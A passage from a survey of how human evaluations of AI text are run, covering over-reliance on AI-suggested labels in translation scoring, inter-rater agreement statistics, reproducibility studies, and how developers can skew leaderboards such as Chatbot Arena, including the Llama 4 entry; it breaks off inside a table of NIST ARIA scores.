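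Zouhar and colleagues give three further reasons for thinking that over-reliance was low. Raters edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become more passive as they went on. They also became more cautious after an obvious, planted AI error, accepting 84% of the AI's marks in the document before it and 73% in the document after it. When GPT-4 had marked nothing in a segment, raters also marked no errors 88% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4 had caught nearly everything.

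The amount of editing stayed constant, which rules out growing complacency, but raters could have relied on the marks too much from the start. The 88% could also be because raters read a segment less carefully when nothing in it is highlighted. Having unaided raters mark the same segments would distinguish between the two possibilities.

The AI had missed all the planted errors, so they don't show whether raters would remove a false mark. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false "major" errors to one document in each of two language pairs. They placed these on one- or two-word stretches that none of three translators had marked, and mixed them with errors that a person had really marked. Professional translators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese-to-English and 24.8% for English-to-German. The typical rater kept fewer, but one kept 78.8%, which would be hidden if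 a researcher reported only the average.

In the same study, translators who reviewed a machine's marks changed or deleted about half of them and added far more than the machine had found. Their final marks generally agreed better with carefully reviewed human marks than marks made from scratch did. Reviewing the machine's marks also took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese-to-English and 2% less for English-to-German. So expert raters can benefit from machine marks without accepting all of them. Schroeder and colleagues, whose crowd workers followed suggestions closely, had suggested that specialists might behave differently. But Riley and colleagues' raters did this work regularly, and the result may not hold for less experienced people.

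### Where AI marks are unsafe

Zouhar and colleagues warn that their protocol may favour systems built on the model that marks the errors. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first under both GPT-4's error marks and the assisted human scores. It may have been the best system, but a model is unlikely to detect a mistranslation that it would make itself. They suggest using two different models to mark errors. This should reduce the problem, although Berzak and colleagues' grammar experiment showed that starting from one program's draft can also inflate the score of another program that makes similar mistakes.

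They also urge researchers not to use the assisted labels to test automatic metrics (programs that score translations), because the metric that made the marks would have an obvious advantage.

The protocol can also leave some segments to the AI alone. GPT-4 found no errors in about a quarter of the segments, and giving all of these a score of 100 instead of using human ratings made only one pair of systems change places in the ranking. This would cut the cost of ranking systems by nearly 25%, but it has the same weakness as using an AI's confident verdicts in fact-checking. If a new system makes fluent mistakes that GPT-4 can't detect, no human rater will see them.

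### What the translation campaigns adopted

WMT has so far used AI more to choose what raters evaluate than to suggest judgments to them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters themselves marked the errors and then, for all but two language pairs, gave a score from 0 to 100. Models helped select difficult texts, and automatic scores determined which systems people would evaluate.

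The results show why WMT still needed human labels. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it well below the best systems. If those raters had started from an automatic system's marks, their rankings might have differed less from the automatic ones.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate almost every system, rather than use automatic scores to drop the weak ones. It also planned a contrastive evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side. The organisers apparently kept to this plan, since the campaign's findings paper, which *Pearmut* (2026) lists as forthcoming, has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". According to a separate WMT (2026) page, the human error marks will also serve as the standard for testing automatic error detectors,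 so marks pre-filled by AI would have been a poor choice.

Showing several translations at once can save time without giving raters a machine's opinion. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators on ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations. Judging three translations at once took 54 seconds per segment, 31% less than the 78 seconds for judging one at a time. GPT-4's marks saved about 10% in the English-to-German study, although the texts and raters were different. Showing three translations at once also reduced the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

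Side-by-side display made raters faster and more consistent, but there is no sign that it made them more thorough. They marked 1.5 errors per segment when they saw three translations, compared with 1.9 otherwise. The display also introduced a small bias, as a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. Showing each system beside a random selection of others spreads this effect fairly evenly.

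### Judging first, with the model afterwards

Another option is to use the model only after raters have finished. *WhoSaidIt* uses this design because of evidence that suggestions influence annotators. One trained annotator per language labelled the sentences. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of labels and some of the cases where a language model disagreed with the annotator. If a case was still ambiguous, the annotator's original label stood.

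The team didn't compare this design with other ways of working, but earlier research that Jain and colleagues review suggests that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to make an initial decision before seeing its advice.

Reviewing only the disagreements would make the model look too good. Take the earlier example of a rater who is right about 80% of comments and a model that is right about 60%, with unrelated mistakes and only two possible labels. Both are wrong on

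0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

of the comments. They agree on these, so nobody looks at them again. Even if a perfect expert settles every disagreement, the model will score 68% against the final labels instead of 60%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the score would be 92%. The random part of *WhoSaidIt*'s review gives some protection, because it can uncover mistakes that the annotator and the model share.

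The expert can also anchor on the model. Showing the two labels in random order, without saying which one came from a person, helps prevent this. To test the model, researchers should keep the raters' first labels and report the model's score against them, even if they use the revised labels for something else.

Raters should also finish the whole set before seeing any of the model's answers, so that its habits don't carry over to later items.

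### Warnings and opposed cases

Warnings are easy to add, but they have had little effect. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, in which six analysts assigned topics to parts of school improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring.

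| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Words analysed per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The adoption rate was 0.41 without the warning and 0.37 with it. Analysts also worked faster after the warning, which doesn't look like careful checking. But they always did the warned condition last, so they may have been faster because of practice. The study had only six people, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results give no reason to rely on a warning.

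An earlier stage of the study, in which two analysts in each condition drew up a list of topics from scratch, was no more encouraging. The pair working alone listed 15 topics, four of which were also on the AI's list. The pair who saw the AI's list without a warning listed eight, including three of the AI's, and the warned pair listed 11, including seven of the AI's. With such small groups, personal differences could explain a lot, but the warned analysts didn't end up further from the AI's list than the unwarned ones.

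Jain and colleagues also warned raters, in several places on the screen, that the AI's output could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. When the AI was wrong, raters still did significantly worse if they saw its full output, so removing the verdict helped more than warning about it.

If raters see a case for each side, they have no single recommendation to copy. In the DeepMind study, one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and the other argued that it was inaccurate. Raters didn't over-rely on either, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than the 67.3% that raters achieved working alone. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

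This was a weak test, because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. In earlier studies they review, debate between AI systems helped mainly when the systems had information that the judge lacked. Debate might therefore work better for a long report that the rater doesn't have time to read than for a single sentence that anyone can check. For now, the evidence favours showing raters sources.

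### Choosing the help and the control

How much AI help raters should get depends mostly on what the labels are for. The recommendations below go somewhat beyond the experiments, which cover fact-checking, translation and topic labels but few other kinds of writing.

| Purpose of the labels | Help raters may see | Control the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | AI labels or error marks; the AI can label high-confidence cases alone | Specialists label a random sample without help, including high-confidence cases |
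| Checking facts in long or specialist outputs | Search results and quotations, without reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores | A control arm, some items with misleading quotations, and a new comparison once raters have practised |
| Ranking several systems | Several systems' outputs side by side; AI error marks only if they come from a model unrelated to any competitor | Unaided ratings for a random sample of every system's outputs, to see whether the ranking changes |
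| Testing an LLM judge, an automatic metric or the AI that provides the help | None until raters have submitted all their first labels | The model's score against those first labels; any later review includes agreements as well as disagreements |
| Measuring readers' taste | None | Hidden sources and a balanced order |
| Making practical decisions, such as moderating comments | Whatever makes the final decisions most accurate | Test cases with independently established answers, with separate results for when the AI is right and wrong |

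## What agreement between raters shows

Researchers often defend human labels by reporting how well the raters agreed. Agreement is reassuring when the raters worked alone, but raters also agree when they copy the same suggestion or when almost every output deserves the same label. The usual agreement statistics can't detect copying, and they differ in how they handle labels that are nearly all the same.

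### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of replies that got the same label from both, here 85%. Some of those matches could be luck. If A called 80% of replies safe at random and B called 75% safe at random, they would still agree on

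0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%

of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. It starts from the average share of each label, which is 77.5% for "safe". With two labels, chance agreement is 2 × 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.35, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.77. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes more common, whereas kappa's grows.

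Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The raters disagreed on 15% of replies. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 35% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.57, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. For error counts, alpha normally squares the difference between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 errors counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

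### When kappa and AC1 part

Raters can seem to agree almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on which coefficient is used to measure their agreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists check individual criticisms from human-written and AI-written peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently checked the same criticisms.

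| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the human reviewer's criticism correct? | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Is the AI reviewer's criticism correct? | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is the criticism? (both kinds) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The first row's coefficients differ so much because the scientists called nearly every criticism correct. If both members of each pair were equally strict, the figures correspond to about 470 criticisms that both called correct, 87 on which they disagreed and 11 that both called incorrect. Chance agreement is 17% under AC1 but 83% under kappa, which leaves little room for the scientists to agree more often than chance.

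There is a good argument for treating AC1 as the main measure, as Kim and colleagues do, because kappa can be 0 even when raters almost always agree. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a software package that scores answers based on retrieved documents. In one part of the test, two people checked 30 statements and disagreed on one, an agreement rate of 96.7%. Kappa was 0 because one of them had called all 30 supported, while AC1 was 0.966.

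But raters need very little skill to get a high AC1 when one label dominates. Two people who each marked a random 90% of criticisms as correct, without reading any, would agree on 82% of them and have an AC1 of 0.78. The scientists' AC1 of 0.81 is barely higher, though it counts as "almost perfect" on a common scale.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which criticisms were incorrect. By the same reconstruction, when one scientist called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI reviewers' criticisms. AC1 is nearly the same for human and AI reviewers, so it doesn't show this difference. The AI reviewers had to support each point with quotations, which may have made their mistakes easier to confirm.

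The rare label is often the one that matters when researchers validate an LLM judge. In another part of Rehman and colleagues' test, two people and an LLM judge looked for statements that the retrieved documents didn't support. The judge agreed with the people on 93.1% of 175 statements, with an AC1 of 0.926, but its kappa was −0.01 because it seldom flagged the same statements as they did. Between the two people, AC1 was only slightly higher, at 0.948, but kappa was 0.615. Kappa is therefore the better measure here of whether the judge can catch unsupported statements.

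Readers can't rely on any single agreement coefficient when one label is rare. The full table of counts has only four numbers, and readers can use it to calculate any coefficient they prefer. If the table shows only a handful of cases with the rare label, the study needs more of them to measure how well raters recognise that label.

### Systems, outputs and single words

Raters can agree on which system is best while disagreeing on most of the details. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) studied models that turn data such as weather readings or phone specifications into prose. Three of the project's researchers marked errors in 240 texts, 60 from each of four systems.

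| What the raters had to agree on | Alpha, all errors | Alpha, "misleading" errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Which words contain an error | 0.369 | 0.020 |
| How many errors a text contains | 0.578 | 0.033 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | 0.902 | −0.072 |

Some of the disagreement about which words to mark was trivial. One rater might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" for the same mistake about a battery. Such differences disappear when the raters only count errors. An error that one rater missed in one text also matters less in an average over many texts.

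The systems also differed a lot, which made them easy to tell apart. In summaries of ice hockey games, one system made 4.47 errors per text and another made 0.22. With four systems of similar quality, the same raters would probably have had a much lower system-level alpha.

Averaging didn't improve agreement on misleading statements, a category for text that suggests something false without stating it. The raters apparently had no shared idea of what belonged in the category, so rating more texts wouldn't have made them agree.

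A study should therefore report agreement at the level at which it draws its conclusion. The 0.902 supports ranking these four systems by total errors, but the relevant figure for testing an automatic error detector against the word-level marks is 0.369. In Svikhnushina and Pu's chatbot ratings, outside raters similarly matched users on the chatbots' averages but not on individual conversations.

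### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suppose there are two possible labels, and two raters working alone agree with each other half the time and with a model half the time. The researchers then show them the model's labels, and each rater adopts the model's label in 60% of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. Each now gives the model's label in

0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80%

of cases. They agree with each other when both give the model's label or both reject it:

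0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Agreement has risen from 50% to 68%, and the calculation does not assume that the model is right. If the raters and the model all chose between the two labels at random with equal probability, their labels would still be right half the time. But if the two labels are equally common, the raters' kappa would rise from 0 to 0.36, which many papers would call "fair".

The effect is easier to overlook when everyone is competent. Take raters who are right 80% of the time and a model that is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. With the same adoption rate of 0.6, a rater ends up right in 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 92% of the cases where the model is right, and in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of those where it is wrong. Overall accuracy is

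0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 80%

which is exactly what it was before.

| | Raters work alone | Raters see the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 94% | 83% |
| Two raters both wrong when the model is wrong | 4% | 46% |

The individual labels are as good as before, but the panel's verdict is much worse because the raters now share many of the model's mistakes. A researcher who saw only the first row would think the suggestions had improved the study.

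A rise in agreement is poor evidence that the model's suggestions helped raters. This includes AI-assisted translation scoring, where raters who saw the same error marks agreed more. The rise doesn't show that the suggestions did harm either, because a more accurate model would have improved the labels as well as raising agreement. Agreement is worth reporting when it is measured between raters who hadn't seen the model's labels.

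### How many raters a panel is worth

Researchers can express the cost of correlated errors as an effective number of raters. If any two raters' errors correlate at ρ, n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3.

| Raters hired | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
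| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

When the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, going from five raters to 100 adds the equivalent of one independent rater. The money would be better spent on more outputs or on raters with a different background. In the example of the competent raters, seeing the model's labels raises the correlation between two raters' errors from 0 to 0.36, so five of them provide about as much information as two independent raters.

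The ρ in this formula is the correlation between raters' errors, not between their scores. Good raters' scores should correlate because some texts are better than others. To estimate ρ, a researcher can subtract a specialist's score from each rater's score and correlate the differences. The estimate will tend to be too high, since any mistake by the specialist affects both raters' differences.

AI reviewers on a panel probably repeat one another more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, and found that both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI models and 3% of pairs from two people. Part of that gap arises because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and had to choose the most important. Still, when three AI reviewers object to the same figure, their agreement is weaker evidence of a problem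 than agreement among three people would be.

### Errors and differences of view

Some disagreements arise because raters make mistakes. If three raters say that a leaflet gives the right tax deadline and two say it doesn't, someone can look up the date to see who is right. But raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, as when three find a joke in a wedding speech funny and two find it cruel. In that case, the split is a finding about how people respond to the joke.

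Asking raters to judge some outputs twice, several weeks apart, helps separate slips from stable differences between raters. Suppose raters repeat their own label 90% of the time. Another rater with the same views and the same number of slips would also match them about 90% of the time. If two raters agree on only 70% of outputs, most of their disagreement comes from a stable difference, which could be in their values or in how they read the instructions. Asking for a short reason usually shows which. Kim and colleagues told scientists to mark a criticism as incorrect if there was "any slight doubt", and gave them no practice session. The scientists may have interpreted "slight doubt" differently, which could explain some of the disagreement about correctness.

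The case for keeping every label is strongest when the people affected by a system have different views. If the outvoted raters all belong to one group, a majority vote removes that group's view from the evaluation. Majority voting also makes an LLM judge look more certain than it should. If 60% of people find each of a set of jokes acceptable, a judge that always answers "acceptable" agrees with the majority on every joke but with only 60% of people.

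Those who want a single answer can respond that much of the disagreement is noise, and that a careless label doesn't reflect a point of view. Small panels also give a poor estimate of how raters divide. When three of five raters choose a label, the share of all similar raters who would choose it could be from about 15% to 95%. Even with 20 raters, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Many decisions need one answer anyway, since a company has to either send a reply or block it.

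It is better to use one checked answer for questions of fact and the spread of ratings for taste, offence and tone, provided there are enough raters to measure the spread or the researchers average it over many outputs. Publishing the individual labels makes sense in either case, because readers can calculate the majority from them but can't do the reverse.

### Running the same evaluation again

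Agreement within a study can't show whether other raters would have reached the same result. The direct test is to repeat the evaluation with new people. The machine learning conference NeurIPS did this with peer review in 2014 and 2021, when two committees independently considered about a tenth of the submissions. Kim and colleagues note that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of papers at random, that share would have been three-quarters, so the committees shared some standards, but chance played a large role.

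ReproHum, a project involving many language technology laboratories, has repeated human evaluations of AI-generated text. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 13% of papers had low enough barriers to repeating the study. Laboratories then repeated selected parts of published studies, usually using the original outputs and following the original instructions as closely as they could, and compared results in a yearly shared task.

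The latest results are in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), probably the last of the series. These four of its repeats range from almost identical results to near reversal:

| What raters judged | One system's original score | Its score when repeated | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which paraphrase is closest in meaning (−100 to 100) | 58 | 57 and 57 | 6 of 6, both times |
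| Readability of questions about children's stories (1 to 5) | 4.71 | 3.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning (0 to 100) | 90 | 46 | 6 of 15 |
| Share of scientific definitions that both raters thought contained an error | 16% | 57% | 1 of 3 |

In the readability study, the new raters gave every system a lower score but ranked them in the same order. Rankings often change less than scores when a study is repeated, so "system A beats system B" is generally a safer conclusion than "system A scores 4.7 out of 5". But this does not always hold. In the third row, the system that scored 90 was the best of six in the original study and the worst in the repeat.

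Belz and colleagues also pooled 26 evaluations repeated since 2023. They measured how much scores varied between runs as a percentage of the average score, corrected for small samples. By their rough thresholds of 10% and 30%, reproducibility was good for eight evaluations, medium for 13 and poor for five.

Evaluations tended to give more repeatable results when they had more raters or only two or three answer options. Scores varied by 16% on average when raters compared outputs, and by 23% when they scored each output separately. The two least repeatable results came from asking people to count things, such as repeated statements or facts that contradicted the data. The measure exaggerates variation when the average count is close to zero, which may partly explain those results. These patterns come from few studies that differed in many ways, so they don't prove that switching to comparisons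 would make a given evaluation more reliable.

Repeating a study only once can also mislead. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe a study in which four people rated how informative meeting summaries were. The systems' scores correlated with the original scores at 0.99 in one repeat and at 0.01 in the other. A laboratory that had run only one repeat would have declared the study confirmed or refuted depending on which one it ran.

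In another case, the two repeat studies agreed better with each other than with the original. Raters compared the fluency of two texts and could call them equal. In one comparison, the original raters chose "equal" 40% of the time, while the new groups chose it 23% and 32% of the time. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran the first repeat and reported it in *ReproHum #0927-03*, had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the raters or from some detail of the set-up.

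When a repeated evaluation conflicted with the original, Belz and colleagues had language models do the same task to see which result their ratings matched. For the scientific definitions, the models ranked the three systems as the original raters had. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original was probably closer to the truth, but they stress that the repeat may have been done well but with an unusual pair of raters. This evidence is inexpensive to collect, but models share errors with one another, so their agreement should count for less than agreement from a third group of people.

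Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that identical experiments can produce different results because of the sample of raters or outputs, or because someone ran one of them badly. They recommend combining comparable studies in systematic reviews, which barely exist in this field. A single team can do something similar on a small scale by giving part of its outputs to a second group of raters, who receive only the written instructions. If the ranking changes, the team can still hire more raters or rewrite the instructions before publication.

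## Keeping the developer from steering the result

A second group of raters can show whether a result depends on who did the rating, but not whether the developer set up the comparison to favour its own system. If the developer picked 200 requests that suit its chatbot, new raters will probably prefer that chatbot on the same requests too, which will make the study look very reproducible.

A developer can influence a human evaluation at six points without touching a single rating.

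| Decision | How it can favour the developer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests to use | The developer picks tasks its system does well | The evaluator draws the requests and keeps them secret until the test |
| Which version to test | The developer enters a version tuned to please raters | The evaluator tests a fixed version that the public can also use |
| How many attempts to count | The developer tests many variants and reports the best | A plan registered in advance states the number of attempts, and the evaluator publishes every score |
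| What to ask raters | The wording rewards the system's strengths | The evaluator writes the instructions and includes them in the registered plan |
| Who hires and pays the raters | Raters hope for more work from the company | The evaluator hires them and doesn't tell them who the sponsor is |
| Whether to publish | Bad results disappear | The contract lets the evaluator publish any result, along with the raw ratings |

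Small differences in the wording of a question can affect the result. A model that writes long answers will do well if raters choose the "more thorough" answer, but perhaps less well if they choose the one they would rather have received. Both questions are reasonable, so readers wouldn't suspect that a developer had tried both and reported the better result. A registered plan, which is a dated public document written before the study starts, prevents the developer from doing this.

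Hiding which system wrote each output prevents most favouritism by individual raters, and hiding the sponsor's name also removes their motive for it. But the firm that runs the study always knows who its client is, and a disappointed client can hire another firm next time. Paying the firm a fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, as does giving it the right to publish.

The right to publish matters even if every study is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten separate studies comparing its system with an equally good rival. At the usual 5% significance level, each study has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the developer. The chance that at least one does is

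1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

The developer could publish that study alone without making a single false statement about it.

### The best of several equal variants

Companies usually build several variants of a model before releasing one. Suppose they are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,200, and that chance moves each measured rating by a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of n variants will then score, on average,

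1,200 + 10 × e(n)

where e(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | e(n) | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1,219 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

On the rating scale that chatbot leaderboards commonly use, a 19-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. That small advantage can be enough to overtake several close rivals.

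Testing the winner again removes the advantage it got from luck, because its new score will average 1,200. If the evaluator combines the old and new ratings, some of that advantage remains. With twice as many new ratings as old ones, the best of 20 would still be about 6 points too high.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 20 variants will score about 42 points above the average. About 33 of those points reflect a real difference in quality, and the rest are luck. A developer that releases this variant deserves the 33 points, but a rival that could enter only one variant could not find its own best one this way.

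### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of such selection comes from the website Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers don't write the requests or hire the voters, so the design avoids several of the problems in the first table.

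In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. The researchers examined records of 2 million comparisons and identified models that companies had tested under code names between January and March 2025. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories.

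The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say Cohere's experience with the site prompted the study.

Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

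The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

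The formula for equal variants gives a result close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation from chance is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 variants would gain about 14 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27, most of which must come from real differences between the variants. Arena's estimate is therefore the better guide to how much luck adds. The simulation better reflects what a company could gain by searching for the variant that voters like most.

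Arena considers that search "a good thing" because it helps companies find their best models. It also says that any developer may test as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The policy, from LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that this hadn't been clear. A laboratory with only one model to enter also gains little from the permission.

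Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They propose setting a public limit, for example three variants at a time per developer, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing the scores seems more important than the limit, since readers who know that a model was the best of 27 can allow for luck.

The companies also learn what voters ask. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's requests. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses an LLM judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such training would help with human voters. The gain is still a reason to keep test requests secret, which is difficult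 on a live site because a model has to receive each request to answer it.

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena. It took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the version "experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public.

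The site then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. They showed that the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The site said Meta should have made clearer that the model was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version that Meta actually released ranked 32nd when the site tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

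Luck alone is very unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Voters may have sincerely preferred the chattier answers, much as users sincerely approve of flattery, so no one need have voted dishonestly. A rule requiring developers to submit the public version would have prevented this, but hiding the models' names couldn't have. Publishing the comparisons let outsiders read the answers and see what voters had rewarded.

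Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that a Meta executive denied accusations of manipulating benchmark scores. But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Arena's rules and customers in late 2026

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer get a score at launch for a model that is available only on Arena, provided the developer confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if the model is doing badly.

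The rules still let developers test multiple variants before choosing which to release, with no stated limit beyond the system's capacity. Arena sends them the results privately, and they may withdraw a variant before its test ends. If they later release a variant they tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes. The rules don't define "enough", though in its 2025 reply Arena mentioned 2,000 new votes for models from developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

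Another change concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When Arena tested a public model, the April version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the developer choose the system prompt. The later version no longer mentions this. A system prompt can make answers longer or friendlier, so a developer who can change it has some room for tuning even if the model is fixed. Evaluators should record the model and the prompt, along with the date and any settings. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run controlled studies of AI with human participants, and they include versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions to the field's problems.

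In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in January. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the revenue to a paid evaluation service. The Chinese news report *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) describes the service's customers as AI laboratories and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks, while arguing that the industry needs a neutral third party.

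Arena takes money from developers whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that any developer has bought a better rank. Voters don't know which model they are judging, so the money is unlikely to affect individual votes. It could more easily affect policy, such as how many private variants a developer may test or when Arena retires a model. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check parts of the calculation. They would learn more if it also published a list of paying developers and the number of variants each had tested.

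### Separate testers and annotators at NIST

A public body can run an evaluation without earning money from the companies whose systems it tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) describes its programme, in which developers submit applications and NIST supplies almost everything else, including the scenarios, instructions, people and scoring.

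NIST splits the human work between testers and annotators. Testers chat with an application through an interface that hides which application it is, then fill in a questionnaire. Some testers act as ordinary users, and others try to make the application break its rules. Trained annotators, who must pass a test before they start, read the conversations and answer set questions about them. NIST doesn't tell them whether a conversation comes from an ordinary user, an attacker or an automated script, though they can sometimes guess. NIST analyses the questionnaires separately to avoid biasing the annotators. If annotators still disagree after a review, NIST keeps their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote.

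Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, with 0 as the lowest risk and 10 as the highest. These are the scores from ordinary use:

| Application and task | Annotators' score | Testers' score |
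|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 3.06 | 1.67 |
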